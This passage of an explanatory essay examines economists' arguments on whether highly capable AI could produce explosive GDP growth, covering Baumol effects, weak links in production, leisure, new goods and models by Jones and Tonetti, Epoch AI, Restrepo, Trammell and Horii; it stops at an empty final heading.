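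Even if growth came in steps, it could accelerate again. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, and suggested that the next might double output in days or weeks. But with so few past steps, there is little basis for predicting whether or when another would come. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

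### From more people to new kinds of goods

Even perfect data would leave a problem, because the main source of growth may have changed. Trammell offers a "tentative guess" that world GDP grew mainly through population growth until the demographic transition, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, on this account, it has grown mainly because new kinds of goods have raised living standards.

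Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains what this means for extrapolation. The premodern economy produced, in effect, a single good: the bundle of food, clothing and shelter needed to survive. Spending couldn't shift much towards anything else, so when output of that bundle grew faster, GDP did too. In a modern economy, people can shift their spending to new goods whose output grows more slowly, so GDP growth can stay moderate even while output of older goods multiplies. Trammell concedes that new farming tools might also count as new goods, but thinks that premodern economies had much more room to grow by making more of the same.

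New goods therefore raise growth in De Long's corrected series, which counts a wider range of goods as extra output, but a slow-growing new good can lower average growth in real GDP. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) also bases a theory of stable GDP growth on a constant flow of new goods.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy attributes the same break to the demographic transition itself, after which labour no longer grew with output. If this is the main reason growth steadied, AI systems that can do human work could make GDP growth accelerate again. On Trammell's account, growth in the number of machines could accelerate, as human population growth once did, without GDP growth accelerating too. We can't tell from the premodern record which account is right, because people living near subsistence had little opportunity to spend their gains on anything new.

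## Why do many economists expect moderate GDP growth even with very capable AI?

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy set the 30% threshold. Two of the economists who reviewed it, Dietrich Vollrath and Ben Jones, thought growth that fast was very unlikely. Vollrath thought so even assuming AI could replace people at every task.

Economists who expect moderate growth usually have one of three reasons in mind, which people often confuse when debating the question. Consumers may not want much more of what AI makes cheap. Firms may depend on some task that AI can't do, however good it gets at the others. Or people may respond to higher productivity by working less.

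### Cheap goods lose their weight in GDP

Economists call the argument about shoppers the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In the earlier example of goods A and B, this effect brought growth down from 26% to 3% in ten years, because the fast-improving good became cheap and lost most of its share of spending.

Vollrath pointed out that factories have become far better at making refrigerators, but hardly anyone owns ten of them. People spend the money they save on services such as holidays, operations and classes. The faster some goods improve, Vollrath argued, the sooner overall growth falls to the rate of those that improve most slowly. Vollrath doubted that AI could make much difference to massages, exercise classes or restaurant meals, and guessed that people would start to pay extra for handmade things because they take so long to make.

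Ben Jones applied the argument to farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so another large improvement in harvesting would barely raise GDP. Jones also cites Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by over 30% a year, while progress has been slow in generating electricity, crossing town, mining, repairing windows and treating broken limbs. Economic growth has not sped up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that many people in 1970, if told that computing would become 100 million times cheaper in half a century, might have expected most workers to become obsolete, but the American economy went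 on growing at about 2% a year.

Both cases are good evidence that a technology can improve enormously without speeding up GDP growth, but they are weaker evidence about AI because computers never accounted for more than a few percent of national income. If AI could do work that now accounts for a third or a half of national income, growth could be very fast before that share shrank.

Davidson similarly replied to Jones that good legal, medical and business advice is scarce, so if AI made it plentiful, incomes could rise a lot before people had all they wanted. Jones saw no reason for a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Jones seems right about the timing, but a good still adds to growth while its share is falling, as good A did.

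Vollrath accepted that some goods might escape the effect. People will probably always want better health, even if the improvement is tiny, but a household needs only a limited number of butlers. If AI invented a new kind of product, spending would shift to it and could keep growth high for a while. Davidson suggested weapons as another exception, because a country trying to outdo its rivals might spend more on them as they got cheaper, and Vollrath agreed.

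### Catch-up by poorer countries

Davidson also argued that most of the world still wants much more than it has. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. If AI brought everyone up to the American level, GWP would rise sixfold, which at 30% a year would take just under seven years. Vollrath thought this was a good counterargument, because billions of people still lack the appliances and houses that Americans have, so the Baumol effect might stay small for a long time. But Vollrath added that if GWP did grow by 30% a year, everyone would soon be rich enough for the Baumol effect to matter.

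Vollrath found a bolder version of the argument less persuasive. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. If everyone reached that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. Davidson thought this wouldn't require much new infrastructure, which seems unlikely if it includes mansions for eight billion people. Vollrath objected that the very rich buy things like hand-spun suits, rather than 60,000 times as many refrigerators as other people. Such suits take an enormous amount of work, so he thought productivity would grow slowly if everyone wanted things like them.

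Ben Jones instead objected that poor countries already fail to use much of the existing technology. Economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Jones had seen no account of how AI would fix these. Davidson replied that a skills shortage is also part of the problem. Skilled people who move to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones, which suggests that a large supply of AI expertise would raise incomes in poor countries.

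Part of this disagreement was about what they were measuring. Jones had taken 30% growth to mean growth in the United States or another technological leader, which cannot grow by catching up with other countries. Davidson had defined it in terms of GWP, which also rises when Nigeria adopts technology that Denmark already has. By the end of the exchange, Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, a single year at that rate would count as explosive growth.

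### Weak links in production

Even if shoppers wanted unlimited amounts of everything, firms might be unable to supply it because of "weak links", tasks that can hold back a whole product if they go badly or slowly. Economists illustrate this with the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle although nearly everything else on board worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

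*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model of the whole economy. Output requires a fixed set of tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so doubling one task while the others stay the same raises output by much less than doubling them all.

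The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Write s for the share of total costs that those tasks took beforehand, and e for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

When e is below one and some tasks are in unlimited supply, the remaining tasks determine how much the economy can make. The table applies the formula to several cases.

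| Tasks in unlimited supply, by share of costs | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.67 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of what labour earns) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the one-third row to represent automating all the thinking work people do at a computer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited amounts of that work would make the economy less than 20% bigger. Spread over ten years, this would add under two percentage points a year to growth.

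The table also explains why Ben Jones and Davidson disagree. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 in the formula above. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds and got a fourfold rise. A 50% rise equals about a year and a half of 30% growth, and a fourfold rise equals a little over five years. Neither would make growth permanently faster, but Davidson's figure allows for several years of explosive growth.

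Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Many studies estimate how easily firms replace workers with machines overall, and Jones and Tonetti argue that this overall elasticity is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. The average in one review of those studies is 0.3, while other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. A low value would also explain why computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite the huge increase in computing power.

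In the model, machines lose income share as they get cheaper at the tasks they already do, but gain it when firms give them new tasks. Computers' share rose for a few years in the 1990s, when new uses for them outpaced the fall in their prices, and later fell. AI's share could rise for longer if AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

### What happens when automation feeds on itself

The formula leaves out the possibility that machines gradually take over the remaining tasks. To include it, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation had progressed since 1950. They asked an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown at least 87% less,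 because better machines would have kept doing the same limited set of tasks.

The researchers call this measurement "heroic", and their result is sensitive to it. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines more than it improves people. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback loop from 2020 with two settings.

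| | Automation continues as in the past | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run result | income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

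With the first setting, whether machines eventually do everything makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. With the second, growth passes 30% a year between 2040 and 2060. One of the paper's two main scenarios thus ends in explosive growth, although people often cite the paper as a case against it. In this fast scenario, the weak links that "tame" the explosion in the paper's subtitle delay it for about 40 years. The calendar dates are less reliable than the length of the delay, because simulated growth jumps to 4.2% as soon as the scenario starts in 2020.

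A single number, Φ, determines which way the loop goes. It measures how strongly growth reinforces itself through research and automation. Above one, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. Below one, and with some tasks always left to people but their share shrinking towards zero, growth eventually settles at

Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. The computer-like setting gives a Φ of about 2. The historical setting gives 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19%, though the economy would take a very long time to get there. The formula is extremely sensitive near one: a Φ of 0.90 would give 9% growth and a Φ of 0.97 would give 32%. The historical data can't support that much precision, so the model says little about growth in the distant future. Its forecast of slow change over the next few decades is steadier. The January 2026 version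 of Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and gave a Φ of 1.4, which does lead to an explosion, yet income in 2060 was still only 19% above its old trend.

In slides from May 2026, Chad Jones raised the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 from nearly 10% to 13% but barely changed the slow scenario's.

### Does the past pace of automation still apply?

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But someone can accept the weak-links model and still expect explosive growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that Jones and Tonetti's model should produce it if automation is assumed to be faster. The post disputes Jones and Tonetti's list of jobs likely to stay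 human for decades, which includes comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. It predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. On that view, the elasticity matters much less, because the remaining weak links, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour.

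This objection has some merit. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI systems to have affected them much, and its rate of automation is based on machines that each did a narrow range of jobs. But 2030 is very soon to expect robots that can rewire old buildings. The blog's evidence is mostly about thinking tasks, with a few demonstrations of robot dexterity, and the blog assumes that progress in physical work will follow.

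Ben Jones pointed out that even if robots could do every job, more machines wouldn't always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars on the same roads wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might slow everyone down. Research can hit a similar limit. If an AI physicist needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

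### Epoch AI's GATE model

Other modellers have started from similar assumptions and found much faster growth. The research group Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) links investment in computing power to the automation of work and then to economic output. As AI takes over more tasks in the model, it adds to the workforce, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

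*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in its default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. The model uses a parameter of −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, which is twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. With that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited output of tasks that make up 30% of costs would raise total output by about 70%. That is enough for three years of growth at 20%, so fast growth well before full automation is less surprising than it sounds.

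In the default simulation, growth also reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The simulation's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, while the largest announced project, Stargate, was worth $500 billion. They therefore added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers who lose a task can't move to another. With all three, growth is about 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asian economies. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

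Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are "overrated". Their simulations show that very fast growth may be possible despite weak links in production, at least if the elasticity is near 0.6. The simulations are less informative about consumer demand. All the tasks in the model go into a single consumption good, so the model can't represent people who have enough refrigerators and spend more on restaurant meals instead.

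Jones and Tonetti's model has the same limitation, because it also combines all tasks into one kind of output. If a modeller relabelled the tasks as goods, the same formula would describe consumers who see different goods as poor substitutes. But their tastes would stay the same however rich they became, and no new goods could appear. Critics who reject one model for having a single good should be equally wary of the other.

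Potlogea and Ho mention further criticisms of the model. It leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of building capable robots and the market power of AI companies, all of which would reduce growth. It also leaves out general improvements in productivity, which would increase growth.

### When computing power can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replace a person at any task, including physical and social ones, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The paper then divides work into two types.

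Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Accessory work can stay at a fixed level, at a bounded price, while the economy grows indefinitely around it. This might include crafts, fine dining and live performance. (A later version of the paper calls it "supplementary" work.)

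Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may help with it. If some of it depended entirely on people, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and moving some computing power to the lagging task would increase output. Once computers can expand every bottleneck, output approaches

A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the value of all human work expressed as an amount of computing power, and A is the output that each unit produces. H stays fixed while Q grows, so human work becomes a tiny part of the total and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the scientific research, output grows faster than computing power by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a β of 3, for instance, computing power growing at 30% a year would bring output growth of about 40%.

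Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth if machines take over every essential task, so Restrepo's result does not refute theirs. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up and doesn't predict how soon it gets there. The paper adds that some human work could survive without slowing growth. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's argument that most paid work isn't important enough to bother automating.

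Restrepo and Vollrath disagree about things like restaurant meals. Vollrath expects people to spend a growing share of their money on them as everything else gets cheaper. By Restrepo's definition, that would make restaurant meals a bottleneck, because their price would keep rising relative to everything else. Restrepo lists fine dining as accessory, but says the true division between the two depends on what people in the future want, which mathematics can't settle. Even if fine dining did become a bottleneck, Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could supply something just as good.

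### More leisure instead of more output

Vollrath's other argument would apply even if AI improved every product equally. Davidson's case for explosive growth draws on models of research, which explain growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and equipment). But GDP also depends on how much labour and equipment people choose to supply, and people have tended to work fewer hours a week and fewer weeks a year as their countries have grown rich.

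People might respond to much higher pay by working less, which would hold down GDP growth. Suppose productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages. Pay would rise by 10% a year, so someone who started work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much by 35, even without promotions. They might well retire early, or work the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes predicted. If everyone did this, productivity could rise rapidly while GDP hardly moved, since a 30% rise in productivity leaves output unchanged if people supply 23% less labour and capital. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the economist Basil Halperin likewise says that people would probably work much less if AI made everything cheap. The extra leisure would make them better off, but GDP wouldn't count it.

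More leisure could hold GDP growth near zero only for a limited time. To cancel out ten years of 30% annual productivity growth, people who now work 40 hours a week would have to cut back to three, and equipment would have to shrink in proportion. Davidson also pointed out that if robots did the work, people could take as much leisure as they liked without reducing output. Vollrath thought that was probably right in the end, though not within the next 50 to 100 years, and added that people might then choose to own fewer robots, since one family can only use so many servants. This last point returns to the argument that people stop wanting more of what machines can make.

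An economist's forecast can depend heavily on whether the question is about productivity or output. When Open Philanthropy asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people at every task, he put the chance at about 0% for GWP and perhaps 20% for productivity. He could have given either answer to a survey question that mentioned only "explosive growth".

The 0% looks overconfident given the rest of the exchange. Vollrath also said that productivity might level off only after rising 100-fold or even 1,000-fold, and that catching up could keep demand strong for a long time. A 100-fold rise could accommodate nearly 18 years of 30% annual growth. Vollrath expected the rise to take decades or centuries, but the Baumol effect alone doesn't show that it must take that long.

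### Something slow, essential and hard to replace

Each of these arguments supports moderate GDP growth only if the economy contains some good or task that improves slowly, that people or firms can't do without, and that they can't easily replace. Vollrath accepted that if every product improved by at least 20% a year, growth would tend towards 20% or more. If the slow work were accessory in Restrepo's sense, the economy could grow without it. And if people readily switched to whatever was cheapest, the fast-improving goods would come to dominate growth. The argument from leisure holds only if the slow, essential thing is people's own work.

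Ben Jones, who is very sceptical about 30% growth, told Understanding AI that robots that match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said explosive growth could happen even if machines couldn't do every task, provided they were good enough substitutes for people overall.

Most of the tasks that might hold growth back are ones that robots can't do yet, such as rewiring an old house, and better robots would be able to do them. Human company is an exception if customers specifically want a person. Machines already make excellent coffee, for example, but many customers still pay for a person to operate them. Korinek told Understanding AI that if only people could supply some goods, such as human connection, those goods would become more expensive relative to everything else.

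## Could GDP growth stay moderate after every job is automated?

Tasks that machines can't do, such as rewiring old houses, might hold back GDP growth. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that even if machines did every job, new goods whose output grows slowly could keep GDP growth moderate. Trammell presents this as a real possibility that economists have overlooked, not as the most likely outcome.

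A forum post from February 2025 gives the simplest version. In it, people at first consume only one good, and its output grows by 2% a year. Whenever its quantity doubles, one more unit becomes worth half as much to them. Then a new technology automates all production and also makes a second good possible. Each additional unit of the second good is worth as much to people as the first.

For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30% a year, compounded continuously. People already have enough of the first good, so all the extra capacity goes into the second, and GDP rises about 67-fold. Progress on the second good then stops, while output of the first starts to double every year. The first good takes 1/67 of spending and keeps that share, because its relative price halves each time its quantity doubles. GDP growth is therefore 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation.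 If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be doubling every year.

This economy goes through 14 years of explosive growth before it slows down. The example also assumes that progress stops in the one good that people want without limit. Trammell's later examples need neither the explosive growth nor the halt in progress, but they rely on a particular kind of preferences.

### When real consumption tracks welfare

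Economists call preferences homothetic if people divide their budget in the same proportions however rich they are. Trammell shows that if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, growth in real consumption is a faithful measure of how much better off people are getting. Homothetic preferences allow economists to rank bundles of goods with a utility function U that satisfies

U(kx) = k × U(x)

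so multiplying everything in the bundle x by k also multiplies U by k. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Prices show how much buyers value the next unit of each good, so they are proportional to marginal utilities. Write Uᵢ for the marginal utility of good i, which is the gain in U from one more unit of it.
2. A good's share of spending is its price times its quantity, divided by total spending. Replacing prices with marginal utilities turns this into Uᵢxᵢ ÷ ΣUⱼxⱼ. For a function with the property above, a theorem of Euler's says that ΣUⱼxⱼ is simply U, so the share is Uᵢxᵢ ÷ U.
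3. Real consumption growth is the sum of each good's share times its growth rate gᵢ, or ΣUᵢxᵢgᵢ ÷ U. Since xᵢgᵢ is the change in the quantity of good i, the sum is the total change in U divided by U, which is the growth rate of U.

The earlier example of goods A and B was a case of this. Its chained index, 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B), is a utility function of the required kind, so it was right to show growth slowing as extra units of A lost nearly all their value. (U only ranks bundles, so doubling it doesn't mean that people are twice as happy.)

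U also depends only on what people consume now. Suppose one good adds 1% to real consumption this year and another adds 2% next year. The total would still be about 3% if the order were reversed.

Real preferences don't meet these conditions, because tastes differ and Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Without common homothetic preferences, growth in one good can change the weight given to later growth in another. Real consumption and real GDP are therefore path-dependent, meaning that they depend on the order of changes as well as the end result.

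### Food and string quartets

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Chad Jones, 2026) uses a two-good economy to show how far GDP and welfare can diverge. At first people have only food, and their productivity in making it grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, for which productivity grows by only 1% a year because four musicians can't play a piece much faster than they used to.

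Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good, and there is a limit to how much anyone can get from either of them. The utility from consuming a quantity c is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

where ū is the limit, θ is a number above one, and c̄ is a constant that makes the utility of consuming nothing equal to zero. If ū is 1 and θ is 2, this simplifies to c ÷ (1 + c). One unit of food then gives a utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and no amount gives more than 1.

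These preferences aren't homothetic. Someone choosing between one unit of food and a hundredth of a unit of each good would take the food. If both options were a million times larger, the same person would take the mixture, because food alone can never give a utility above 1.

The table below uses these values for ū and θ. It assumes that workers can make ten units of food per person when the string quartet appears, and that performances are at first just too expensive for anyone to buy. GDP growth is the average of the two productivity growth rates, weighted by spending.

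| Years after the invention | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | GDP with quartets | GDP without quartets | Utility with quartets | Utility without quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 52% | 3.1% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 27% | 2.1% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 7% | 1.3% | 11 | 132 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

After a century, GDP is 12 times higher in the economy that never had quartets, and growth in the other economy is approaching 1%. Yet people are better off with quartets, because they could have kept spending everything on food and chose not to.

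Suppose the people with quartets gradually forget how to play them. They end up with as much food as the other economy and nothing else, so the two economies are identical. But losing the quartets can only reduce their real GDP, so their statistics show less than 11-fold growth, while the other economy's show 132-fold growth.

Better price data wouldn't fix this. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined a society whose only consumption good is horses. People there would prefer ten horses to five, but even an unlimited number might leave them worse off than a middle-class American today. Yet a consumption index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would rise without limit.

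Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of product by how much income people would need to be equally well off without it. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell objects that for some products, no income may be enough. Someone with infinite money who could buy only horses might still prefer a modest income and access to modern products. The GDP-B surveys could in principle measure the gain from a new good, but they can't express horses and smartphones as amounts of the same thing. Trammell and Jones instead try to infer welfare from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

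### Why GDP has looked reliable so far

Richer countries are clearly better places to live, which may seem odd if GDP can be this misleading. Trammell responds with a longer list of goods, in which output of food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run GDP growth is (5/n)%, so it is 2.5% with two goods and 0.5% with ten, although people with ten goods are better off.

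In everyday comparisons, GDP in this world would still seem to track living standards. At any given time, countries with higher GDP could afford more of the goods that exist. A bad harvest or a recession would lower both GDP and living standards, and over the centuries both would rise. GDP would fail only in comparisons between possible futures, such as one with two goods and one with ten, and economists couldn't test those comparisons because they would have data only from the future that happened.

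The example assumes that later inventions improve more slowly, which is often false. Semiconductors, a recent invention, have improved much faster than musical performances. Trammell accepts this but gives two reasons why more variety could still mean slower growth. First, a fixed number of researchers must spread their effort over more goods. Second, if producers learn mainly by producing, they may improve slowly at making a new good while they make little of it.

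### When every good becomes free

One of Trammell's models has no slow-improving goods. The economy's capacity to produce each good becomes infinite at some date, after which everyone can have as much of that good as they want for free. GDP growth still stays constant throughout.

There are infinitely many goods, each numbered by the date it becomes free. At time t, a good n that is not yet free will become free after a time i = n − t. Its productivity is 1/i and its price is i, so the price falls steadily to zero. Consuming a quantity x of any good gives a utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Total utility is the sum of this over all goods, and each person can spend ¼ at each moment.

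The growth rate follows in five steps:

1. People spread their budget so that marginal utility divided by price, e^(−x) ÷ i, is the same for every good they buy. Calling that common value λ gives x = −ln(λi).
2. Total spending, the integral of i × x over the goods people buy, has to equal ¼. This works if λ is 1. People then buy the quantity x = −ln i of each good with i between 0 and 1, and none of the goods further down the line.
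3. A good's share of spending is its price times its quantity, divided by ¼, which comes to −4i ln i.
4. As each unit of time passes, i falls by one unit, so the quantity of a good rises at the rate 1/i. Dividing by the quantity itself gives a growth rate of −1 ÷ (i ln i).
5. Share times growth rate is 4 for every good, whatever its i. Adding this up over all goods from i = 0 to i = 1 gives GDP growth of 4, or 400% per unit of time.

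The unit of time can be anything. If it is a century, GDP grows by 4% a year, and each good becomes free a hundred years after it is first sold.

| Years until the good is free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth in quantity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.9% |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.39 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 22% |
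| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 145% |

Output of a good grows explosively in the last weeks before it becomes free, but by then people spend almost nothing on it and have moved their money to goods that are still scarce. Total utility rises by one unit every century, without limit, as one good after another becomes free.

Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so if people read only old stories, the output of reading material would already have exploded. Instead, people spend their money on new books. The economist James Bessen has documented a similar pattern in several major categories of goods. Each took a growing share of GDP as it became more abundant, then a shrinking share once people had nearly enough of it.

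The result depends on people getting enough of each good, so that its share of spending shrinks as its growth speeds up. These two effects cancel exactly in this model because of the formulas Trammell chose, but other formulas with the same general shape could also keep growth moderate. The result also depends on new goods continuing to appear. If inventors stopped at some last good, people would have to spend their whole budget on the few goods that weren't yet free, and GDP growth would rise without limit as those goods approached the dates when they would become free.

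GDP growth also stays constant only because goods move along the line at a constant speed. If AI made everything in the model happen ten times faster, GDP would grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. So the model is good evidence that the output of each good can explode without GDP growth exploding, but it doesn't show that automation would leave GDP growth unchanged.

Trammell takes seriously the possibility that GDP growth could stay moderate after every job is automated. Trammell sees two gaps in the argument that robots could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten by doing everything people would have done, but 100 times faster. First, some technologies may have to come one after another, however many robots work on them. Second, robots could change what gets invented as well as how soon. If they sped up the arrival of new goods more than they sped up research as a whole,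 people could be better off while GDP grew more slowly.

### Horii's theory of steady growth

Horii reached a similar result while trying to explain why American income per person has grown so steadily since about 1830. Most growth theories explain this by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially, which usually requires past research to help new research by exactly the right amount. Horii assumes only that a constant number of new goods appears each year. Measured GDP can then grow at a steady rate forever if goods get cheaper relative to newer ones as they age and people spend little enough on very old goods.

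In Horii's main model, producers improve quickly at making a new good and more slowly as it ages. GDP growth is the average rate of improvement across goods of all ages, weighted by spending, and in the long run it equals

β × (ψ − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

where β is how fast the newest goods improve. The number ψ, which is below one, measures how much past improvements to a good help with further ones. The elasticity of substitution between goods is ε, and it has to be smaller than ψ. One of Horii's numerical examples sets β at 4%, ψ at 0.9 and ε at 0.8, which gives GDP growth of 2% a year. If ε were 0.5, people would spend less on old, cheap goods that hardly improve any more, and growth would be 3.2%.

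The number of new goods per year doesn't appear in the formula. In Horii's simulation, a permanent 10% rise in research productivity permanently raises the number of inventions by 10%, but GDP growth rises only temporarily before returning to its old rate, because the larger flow of new goods eventually joins a larger stock of old ones. AI that only invented more goods would have the same temporary effect in this model. GDP growth would double permanently if AI also doubled β, the speed at which new goods improve.

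Horii assumes that individual goods improve ever more slowly, while Trammell assumes that they improve ever faster until they are free. GDP growth is steady in both models because spending keeps moving to newer goods.

Like Trammell, Horii finds that GDP understates the benefit of new goods. One measure of this benefit is the extra money people would need to be as well off as people in the future if they could buy only today's goods at today's prices. In Horii's main model, that amount becomes infinite after a finite time, less than 200 years with the numbers above. Horii asks whether anyone would accept an arbitrarily large budget to live 200 years ago, when even the rich had almost no effective medicine.

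GDP can also overstate gains in welfare. In another version of the model, people buy new things only because they prefer whatever is new, as with fashion. GDP then grows forever, although their utility at any moment stays the same. Horii adds that advertising could raise measured growth by drawing people to newer goods, even if the appeal of those goods is an illusion.

### Is this the Baumol effect under another name?

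In the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that the slowdown was "still basically Baumol". Riedel rewrote the example to show this, making both goods available from the start and having productivity in each grow at its own constant rate. People buy only the fast-improving good until they have enough of it, then start buying the slow one, and GDP growth falls towards the slow rate. This version involves no automation or invention. On this view, the slowdown depends on people's preferences, and past growth should be a reasonable guide to them.

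Trammell accepted the Baumol label for his argument but thought it differed from the usual version in an important way. People who invoke the Baumol effect against explosive growth usually have in mind a good that only humans can make, such as handicrafts. Others reply that no such good seems to matter enough to buyers to hold back the whole economy. Trammell's version doesn't depend on a human-only good, because robots can make both goods in it.

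Riedel answered that automation normally means making existing things more cheaply, and struggled to think of a product that an economy could make only with full automation. The only suggestion was paintings by human artists of a world in which machines did everything else. Trammell then retitled the post to say it was about full automation together with new goods. The correction was fair, because automation alone doesn't cause the slowdown in any of these examples.

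Riedel also thought that slow growth after such a transformation would imply that people, or the AI systems if they control the economy, have odd preferences. Some people would like to build computers the size of Jupiter or explore the Andromeda galaxy, and their demand for such projects wouldn't soon be satisfied. As long as they kept spending on them, Riedel expected rapid GDP growth.

Trammell replied that the slowdown doesn't require strange preferences, and pointed to the model in which every good becomes free. People in that model value all goods in the same way and get enough of each. It also wouldn't be a coincidence if spending shifted to slow-growing goods just as automation arrived, because the technology that automated production would also change which products were possible. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows what people that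 rich would want.

Wanting only so much of each good is not odd, since most people feel that way about food, but Riedel's objection has force even if only some people have unlimited ambitions. If those people accounted for 10% of all spending, and the things they bought doubled every year, they alone would add ten percentage points to GDP growth. Growth would stay moderate only if their share of spending were small or their projects ran into limits of their own.

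Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, suggested that the answer depends on how people make new goods. In the past, new goods often needed a lot of labour at first, so their output was slow to increase. Tadepalli expected the slowdown not to happen if machines could make the next new goods from the start. Trammell replied that GDP growth can stay constant even if output of every good, including new ones, grows faster and faster. This is true in the model, but only if even newer goods keep arriving at a steady pace.

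### Trammell's odds

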